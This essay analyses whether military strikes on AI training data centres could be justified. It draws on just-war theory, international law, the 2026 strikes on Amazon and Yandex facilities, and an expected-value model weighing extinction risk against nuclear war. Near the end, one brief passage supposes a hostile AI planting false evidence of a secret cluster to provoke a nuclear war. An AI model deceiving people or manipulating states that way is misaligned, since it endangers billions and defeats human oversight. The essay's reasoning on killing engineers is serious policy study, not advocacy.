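When the Effective Altruism Forum reprinted Singer's article, one reader answered that any philosophy that ranks problems by importance can be used to excuse atrocities. People could have said the same about Singer's own concern for billions of farmed animals. That is a good reply to the comparison with Stalin. The reader also wrote that no prominent researcher on existential risk had publicly recommended violence, which is less convincing because Bostrom had recommended a readiness for preemptive strikes in a 2002 paper.

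Torres's objection is much stronger against sacrificing people today to settle the galaxy than against stopping an ASI that would kill those same people within a few years. Singer's advice doesn't settle the matter either, because preventing everyone's death serves the interests of people alive today. The warning still matters, but only for a practical reason: leaders who believe that everything is at stake stop listening to objections, whether or not that belief is correct.

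### Who declares the emergency?

Walzer knows that politicians abuse the word "emergency". Churchill was already using the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, when by Walzer's account there wasn't one. Walzer's best example of a justified exception is Britain's bombing of German cities, but Britain abused the exception by continuing for almost three years after the real emergency had ended, and by attacking Dresden when it had practically won the war.

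The philosopher C. A. J. Coady concluded in 2004 that it would be better to have no exception for supreme emergencies. He objected that Walzer offers it to states and political communities but not to revolutionaries or other groups, who may also believe they face a catastrophe. If everyone may use the exception, terrorists will use it too, so Coady would condemn attacks on civilians outright. Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* also rejects the idea that an emergency can override civilians' immunity.

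Walzer raises a further difficulty, which critics such as Daniel Statman have pursued. A man whose life is in danger may not kill an innocent bystander to save himself, so it's unclear why a nation may. Walzer considers whether the larger number of lives at stake explains the difference, but this would give large nations more rights than small ones. He concludes that we can live in a world where people sometimes murder individuals but not in one where they enslave or massacre whole peoples. This is more a conviction than an argument, but it becomes more persuasive when the danger is extinction, because the bystanders would also die if nobody acted.

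An absolute ban also has an obvious weakness, because a rule that lets all of humanity die to avoid killing one innocent person no longer protects anybody. Coady offers a better lesson, which is about who decides when an exception applies. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether a country's enemies could use the idea as well. In the case of ASI, they certainly could. A state building it might say that its rivals will dominate it, that only an ASI can save it, and that this supreme emergency entitles it to continue and to attack anyone who interferes. An exception that each side can declare for itself will start wars, which is why schemes for judging the evidence beforehand are so important.

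### Preventive war as a general practice

European monarchs once thought preventive war respectable. When the childless king of Spain died in 1700 and left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France, Britain and its allies fought a long war to keep France from becoming too strong. Supporters of such wars argue that an early war does less harm than a late one, because the enemy is still weak. Walzer answers that power is always shifting, so states that accept this argument will fight again and again, often over dangers that never arrive. The Swiss jurist Vattel used the Spanish case to define when prevention is legitimate, but even he concluded that the allies had been too suspicious.

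Walzer would let a state strike before an attack, and much earlier than the *Caroline* formula allows, but only against a "sufficient threat". The other side must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. An AI laboratory that may lose control of its model increases the danger but doesn't intend harm. Walzer says that, natural disasters aside, people can only be threatened "by someone who is threatening" them. An ASI that escaped by accident would be between a natural disaster and an attack, and his theory has no category for it.

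In "Preventive War" (2004), the philosopher David Luban argued that if every state had a right to preventive war, hostile neighbors such as India and Pakistan could attack each other out of fear, and the right itself would give each more reason to fear the other. Any serious military buildup would become a cause for war. Luban allowed a narrow exception for states threatened by a "rogue state", meaning one that has a violent record and ideology and is building up its weapons.

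This is a strong argument against strikes on AI projects, because the United States and China could each claim such a right against the other today. Limiting the right to strikes on large projects that had refused inspection would help, but governments would still disagree about which projects qualified. Luban's own exception would help little, because a peaceful, law-abiding country can lose control of an AI as easily as a rogue state can.

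In a 2006 preface, Walzer is more permissive about measures short of war. Between 1991 and 2003, an embargo, UN inspections and no-fly zones kept Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his weapons. These measures involved some force, including the bombing of radar sites, but Walzer thinks they were much easier to justify than an invasion because they avoided war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He also thinks they failed to prevent the 2003 war partly because the United States had to do nearly all the work. If other countries had helped, the United States would have found it harder to abandon them.

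Walzer was writing about regimes with a history of aggression or massacre, but his main reason applies quite well to ASI. Blocking shipments of chips or insisting on inspections would be far easier to justify than bombing, and the countries most opposed to airstrikes should be the most eager to help with these measures. A single strike on a data center in a weak country might also count as force short of war, but a strike on a nuclear power would not, because the attacker can't know how far the conflict will escalate. Walzer says leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about the consequences of a war when other people will bear the risk.

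### Can people lose their immunity by creating a risk?

Some of the people in the data center may not be innocent victims. Jeff McMahan, one of Walzer's main critics, thinks that whether you may kill someone in defense depends on whether that person is morally responsible for a wrongful threat, not on whether he wears a uniform or means any harm. In one of his examples, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control by bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan argues that the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to survive, because she chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk, and it's fairer for her to bear the harm than the pedestrian, who did nothing.

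By this standard, an engineer who knowingly helps to build an ASI seems more liable than the driver. The risk is much greater, it falls on everybody, and some of the people doing this work say it might kill us all. The night guard, the cleaner, the family across the road and employees in another building who write software for hospitals are not liable in the same way. Someone who took the job without being told of any danger is at most slightly responsible.

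McMahan's view helps an advocate of strikes more than Walzer's does, but it makes liability depend on whether the threat is real. The driver is liable because her car really is about to hit someone. If the car were going to miss, killing her would wrong her even if the pedestrian had made a reasonable mistake. An ASI project with a 10% chance of killing everyone has a 90% chance of being like the car that misses, so bombing it would most likely kill people who had not lost their right to life.

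Imposing a 10% risk of death on eight billion people seems to be a serious wrong, whatever happens afterwards, and that is enough to make the engineers liable to some harm. They could fairly lose their jobs, their equipment and perhaps their freedom. It is much less clear that they are liable to be killed, because we don't usually kill people for recklessness when we can stop them another way.

An attacker could usually avoid killing people. The danger comes from the chips and the model, so the attacker could warn the staff to leave and destroy the building at night. But the engineers could then start again elsewhere, and a government that wanted a lasting result would be tempted to kill them, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Walzer allows attacks on munitions workers while they are in the factory making weapons for an army at war, but not when they are at home. Engineers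 in a country at peace aren't supplying an army at war, so even this limited permission doesn't cover them. A government could justify killing them at home only in a real supreme emergency, and by Walzer's standard it would still be guilty of murder.

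## How does the harm of a strike, including nuclear war, weigh against the risk from AI?

If a strike on a data center led to a nuclear war, the engineers and guards in the building would be a tiny fraction of the dead. A government has to weigh such harms against the danger the strike would remove. Lawyers and moral philosophers both call this weighing proportionality, but they mean different things by the term.

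### Legal and moral proportionality

The law allows a state to use only the force needed to repel an attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ thought that American forces had exceeded this limit in April 1988, when they attacked several Iranian ships and oil platforms in response to the mining of one warship, which did not sink. In its judgment against Uganda, the Court remarked that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns many hundreds of kilometers from the border did not seem proportionate to the rebels' raids.

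If a training run counted as an armed attack, bombing only the data center would probably pass this test, because it would do no more than stop the run, but bombing the country's whole power grid would probably fail.

It is less clear whether the attacker must also count the risk of nuclear war. In 1996 the ICJ told states to bear in mind the dangers of nuclear weapons before using them in self-defense, but it didn't say this about a conventional strike that might provoke a nuclear response. If the strike was lawful, nuclear retaliation would be a crime by the other side, and a state does not normally lose its right to resist because the aggressor threatens something worse. Otherwise Ukraine could not lawfully defend itself against Russia. So the risk of nuclear war probably has only a small effect on the legal test, for instance as a reason to choose sabotage over missiles if both would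 work.

In "Proportionality in the Morality of War" (2005), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that harms of every kind count against a war, but only some benefits count in its favor. For example, damage to the economy is a reason not to fight, but a government can't justify a war on the grounds that it would end a recession. By the same reasoning, a government that bombed a rival's data center couldn't count the rival's lost AI revenue as a benefit.

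The harm from retaliation counts morally against a strike, even though somebody else would launch the missiles. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO could probably have fought lawfully to free the country if its government had asked for help. Most people think fighting would still have been wrong because it might have started a nuclear war.

### What happened when data centers were bombed

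Two campaigns in 2026 showed how much ordinary life depends on data centers. Neither was meant to stop superintelligence.

On March 1, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Lawfare reports that Iran justified the strikes by claiming the US military used the data centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. There is no public evidence for this. A list that The Intercept attributes to the quasi-official Tasnim News Agency named dozens more facilities as suitable targets, including some owned by Microsoft and Google.

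Cloud companies spread their systems over separate "availability zones" so that customers can carry on if one fails. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the attack impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Inverarity (2026), in *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat*, reports that, as a result, mobile and phone banking failed intermittently at two large banks, payment firms reported disruption, and Careem, the region's leading taxi and delivery platform, took 48 hours to recover fully.

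In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine. bdnews24's *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that one of them, in Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to develop its AI model. This is probably the closest anyone has come to bombing an AI project in a nuclear-armed country, although President Zelensky presented the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

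The outages hit digital banks and supermarkets, and Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) mentions failures as far away as Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. The outages also affected glucose monitors, which people with diabetes use to check their blood sugar, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026).

A strike on a data center used only for training models would do less of this kind of harm, because the center would have no customers. But companies often train models and serve customers from the same site, as Yandex seems to have done at Sasovo. A strike would disrupt the fewest people during construction, before anyone depends on the building, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

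### Is a civilian training cluster a lawful target?

Even a government that has the right to use force must choose lawful targets. Humanitarian law applies to each attack and, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out, binds both the aggressor and the victim. It would apply from the first strike, because bombing another state starts an armed conflict with it.

The law forbids attacks on anything that isn't a military objective. A building qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage under the circumstances.

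A civilian training cluster may well meet neither condition. If a company is training a general-purpose model and has no military customers, its cluster contributes nothing to any army. "Purpose" covers future use, but according to Just Security, military use must be almost certain. A contract with an army wouldn't be enough unless this particular building served the army or was going to. After training ends, a data center isn't a target merely because soldiers use a model that was trained there.

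The fear of losing control of an AI doesn't help make it a military objective. An AI that escapes and kills everyone contributes nothing to its maker's military action, and preventing extinction isn't a military advantage in the usual sense. Similarly, a chemical plant doesn't become a military objective because it might poison a city by accident, even if its owner runs it badly.

Michael Schmitt would let states strike first in the last window of opportunity, but he strictly limits what they may hit. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt (2026) writes that civilian infrastructure becomes a lawful target only if it meets both conditions. He counts only genuine military gain as an advantage, not economic damage or pressure on the enemy to give up, according to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*. He also judges each facility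 on its own, so an attacker couldn't bomb one laboratory because another in the same industry works for the army.

The law of targeting, like the law of self-defense, is a better fit for the threat of a state using AI to overpower its rivals than for the threat of humans losing control of AI. A cluster that trains models for weapons or war planning would be a military objective, and a half-built one might be too if the government clearly planned to use it that way.

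The attacker also has to know these facts before it strikes. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must treat the building as civilian if it lacks enough information. Iranian state television reportedly said that Iran struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but Iran should have identified that role first. A suspected ASI project would be hard to verify from outside.

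Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether attacking them is legal. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, accepts that such a center may be a legitimate target. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue that humanitarian law generally prohibits attacks on data centers, partly because a missile can't hit only the military servers in a building. They think Iran's strikes were likely war crimes. Just Security reaches no final verdict because the public doesn't know what the buildings were used for, and this caution seems right.

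Experts had similar doubts about the Yandex strikes. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* cites a researcher at RUSI, a British defense institute, who thinks the strikes likely violated humanitarian law. Kubo Mačák, an expert on that law, said running military AI tools could make a data center a lawful target, but hosting propaganda accounts could not.

If the building is a military objective, the attacker must still compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of that particular attack. Injuries caused by the failure of medical services count as civilian harm, but a blocked banking app normally doesn't. The lives that a strike might save from AI have no clear place in this comparison, because the attacker may weigh civilian harm only against military advantage. An attack on a civilian building could therefore be unlawful even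 if it would save millions of lives in expectation.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed an end to international food trade and 4,400 explosions, which would kill about 360 million people directly. Their highest estimates for a war between India and Pakistan were above 2 billion deaths.

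Newer work supports the danger to crops but not necessarily the death toll. Researchers at Penn State calculated in 2025 that the largest of these wars could cut the world's maize harvest by about 80%. The main dispute is about how much soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found far less soot at that height, and no nuclear winter. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at almost every step from the explosions to the food supply.

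### Would a nuclear power retaliate?

No state has ever answered a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had the bomb. India struck Pakistani air bases in May 2025. Ukraine damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons in June 2025 and then hit Yandex's supercomputers. Reid Pauly studied war games that American officials played during the Cold War and concluded in 2018 that most players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

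This record is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous case, because the United States has never deliberately bombed Russia or China since they acquired nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already fighting for its existence when it struck Russia. There have also been only a few attacks on nuclear powers, so we can't conclude from the absence of nuclear retaliation that the chance of it is below, say, 2%.

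The risk of nuclear retaliation depends heavily on the size of the strike. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear weapons against conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The loss of one building would hardly do that. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But bombers might have to fight their way to a data center deep inside China. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in "Would China Go Nuclear?" (2017) that a conventional American campaign could threaten radars and command systems that China's nuclear forces also need. China's leaders might then use those forces for fear of losing them.

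Sabotage by computer seems safer than bombing. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in a 2019 survey experiment that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a bombing that did the same damage. The respondents were members of the public, but leaders have also tended to respond mildly to cyberattacks.

### A worked comparison

A simple model can show how much nuclear risk would be worth taking. Let *p* be the chance that the project would cause extinction if nobody stopped it, *s* the chance that the strike would stop it, and *d* the chance that no other project would take its place. The strike then reduces the risk of extinction by

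*r* = *p* × *s* × *d*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *s* is 50% and *d* is 20%, so *r* is 1%. If we round the world's population down to 8.2 billion, the strike saves 82 million lives in expectation. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the strike saves more lives than it takes only if it raises the chance of such a war by less than about 1.6 percentage points (82 million divided by 5 billion).

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The 10% figure is the AI Impacts median for AI development as a whole, so it is probably too high for a typical project. If *p* is 1%, the strike saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, and an added nuclear risk of only 0.16 percentage points, or about one chance in 600, would cancel that benefit.

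If future generations count, the chance that the war would lead to extinction matters most, because, as Parfit argued, survivors could rebuild. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) debated such risks, gives a rough idea of this chance. The median expert gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55% chance that they would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 4% and 0.074%. These figures imply that roughly 2% to 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, although dividing one median by another is crude.

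If the figure is 5%, a strike lowers the total risk of extinction as long as the nuclear risk it adds is less than *r* divided by 5%:

| Chance that the project causes extinction (*p*) | Reduction in extinction risk (*r*) | Expected lives saved today | Most nuclear risk worth adding, counting people alive today | Most nuclear risk worth adding, if only the chance of extinction matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
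| 10% | 1% | 82 million | 1.6 points | 20 points |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8.2 million | 0.16 points | 2 points |

A 20% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people means 1 billion expected deaths, while a strike would save an expected 82 million people alive today. That should worry anyone who judges a strike by expected lives. The expected lives saved could exceed the expected deaths only if we count people who don't exist yet, and many philosophers distrust such calculations because they lead to this sort of fanaticism.

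In the same tournament, both groups thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These forecasts are out of date. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

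The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked about nuclear war again in 2024. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. By the experts' estimate, 1.6 percentage points is about the nuclear risk the world faces in six or seven ordinary years. It's hard to be confident that an American strike on Russia or China would add less than that. A strike on a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector would add almost nothing, so it would pass this test easily, and the case against it would have to rest on other grounds.

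### Which inputs matter most?

The case for a strike depends heavily on the chance that no one replaces the project. If a dozen companies are close behind, *d* might be 2% instead of 20%, and a strike could add at most 0.16 percentage points of nuclear risk and still be justified, even if *p* is 10%. If the United States and China had already stopped and were dealing with a single holdout, *d* might be 80%, and the limit would rise to 6.6 points. An agreement to halt would therefore strengthen the case for a strike more than better bombs would.

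The Yandex strikes suggest that *s* can be high. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), citing an investigation by T-invariant, reports that all three of Yandex's AI supercomputers stopped working. The data centers cooled their machines with outside air, so soot got into the servers and caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take half a year, and replacing the chips could take years because of sanctions. UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet writing about an enemy's losses, so its report calls for some caution. Even if the report is right, the strikes did little to reduce the danger from AI worldwide, because Yandex was not among the leaders in AI.

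The answer depends just as much on the science of nuclear winter. If a war killed only the 360 million people whom Xia and colleagues expect to die directly, the strike in the first example could add up to 23 percentage points of nuclear risk and still save lives in expectation. The unresolved dispute about soot can change this limit more than tenfold.

### Can anyone use invented probabilities?

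Someone could reasonably say that the model is worthless because nobody knows the inputs. If *p* could be from 1% to 50%, *s* from 20% to 80%, and *d* from 5% to 50%, *r* could be from 0.01% to 20%, so a government that wants to bomb its rival can pick inputs that justify an attack.

Because these chances are guesses, a favorable calculation isn't enough reason to order a strike. It's still worth considering, since a leader who decides by instinct is also guessing at them. The model is most useful for finding the claims a government would have to defend in public, such as why rivals wouldn't finish the same work six months later and why it was so sure that Russia wouldn't retaliate. If the government couldn't defend either claim, its estimate of *p* would hardly matter.

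The model also gives all deaths equal weight, which a deontologist would reject. If deaths in a war the attacker provoked counted double, the limit would fall from 1.6 points to 0.8.

### What if rivals reason the same way?

Either the United States or China could use the model. Each government would probably think its own laboratories were careful and the other's were reckless, so each might conclude that only the other's project was dangerous enough to destroy.

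Two nuclear powers that had bombed each other's territory would be at war, and the added nuclear risk would be far above 1.6 points. This would be true even if both strikes succeeded, which might look beneficial in the model because fewer projects would be left to replace the two leading ones. Countries did retaliate in kind in 2026. Four days after Iran hit the Amazon data centers, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, and Ukraine hit Yandex within weeks of Russia's September attacks.

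Strikes could also spread to states outside the dispute. UNIDIR warns that cloud systems often run across several countries, so a government may feel compelled to attack neutral countries to cut off its enemy's computing. A company could train a model on chips rented in five countries, and a coalition might then have to bomb the chips in all five to stop it.

### Would strikes drive projects underground?

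A builder that expects to be bombed will protect its chips. The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* describes an August 2026 decree that lets the Russian government temporarily take over critical facilities whose operators don't protect them well enough. Operators were reportedly preparing to spend more on physical defenses even before the Yandex strikes.

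A buried data center would lower *s* for the next strike. Secrecy could also raise *p*, because outside researchers couldn't test the model and staff would find it harder to warn anyone. If the coalition had to strike again every two years to keep the risk down, five strikes that each added half a point of nuclear risk would add about 2.5 points, more than the first example allows.

This objection is weaker where chips are scarce. An isolated country that lost its only large cluster might go years without chips to put underground. The objection is strongest for strikes on China or the United States, which have their own chip industries.

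### Does nuclear brinkmanship work?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics in the effective altruism movement asked readers to imagine his policy applied to the United States. Suppose China gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or it will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The US government would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It would probably speed up its AI work, hide its data centers and spend less time on safety. After six months, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war.

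This is a realistic picture of how a great power would respond to such a demand. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann also found, in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), that nuclear weapons do little to help states win concessions by threats. But nuclear powers do sometimes back down. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba under the threat of an American attack, though it got concessions in return, including a secret promise that American missiles would leave Turkey. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, far higher than the worked example allows.

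The critics also argued that a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. Governments that worried about AI could spend enormous sums on making it safe, cut off a holdout's supply of chips or impose sanctions. These measures would lower *p* before anyone considered bombing. The argument is strong, but it assumes that governments have time for these measures and that money can solve the technical problem, both of which Yudkowsky doubts.

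An unusual argument against a strike is that a hostile AI might want a nuclear war, and could try to start one by planting false evidence of a secret cluster in Russia so that the coalition attacks it. This assumes that the AI could survive the war and the loss of the factories and power stations it depends on. But governments have reason to worry about false evidence even if they doubt that an AI would plant it, because false claims about Iraq's weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion.

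### Could the threat make strikes unnecessary?

Supporters of announced enforcement can reply that these calculations are about a strike, while the purpose of the threat is to make strikes unnecessary. Suppose a coalition announces that it will destroy any training cluster above an agreed size, and nine of the ten governments that would have built one decide not to. The coalition then has to bomb only one cluster. It prevents the other nine projects without any deaths, and it runs the nuclear risk of one strike instead of ten.

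The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterring someone from starting something and compelling them to stop. Deterrence is usually easier, because a government that hasn't started can hold back without public humiliation. The imagined Chinese ultimatum is compulsion, since OpenAI already exists. A rule that applied to everyone, announced before a holdout had spent billions on its cluster, would have a much better chance of working. Offering safe AI technology in return for compliance would improve that chance further.

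But a threat deters only if the builder believes it, so the coalition's leaders would have to be willing to strike if deterrence failed. The governments that went ahead anyway would mostly be those that had nuclear weapons or strongly believed the coalition was bluffing, so a strike on them would be more dangerous than average. Announcing the threat would also make it harder for the coalition to back down, even if it had new evidence that the cluster was harmless.
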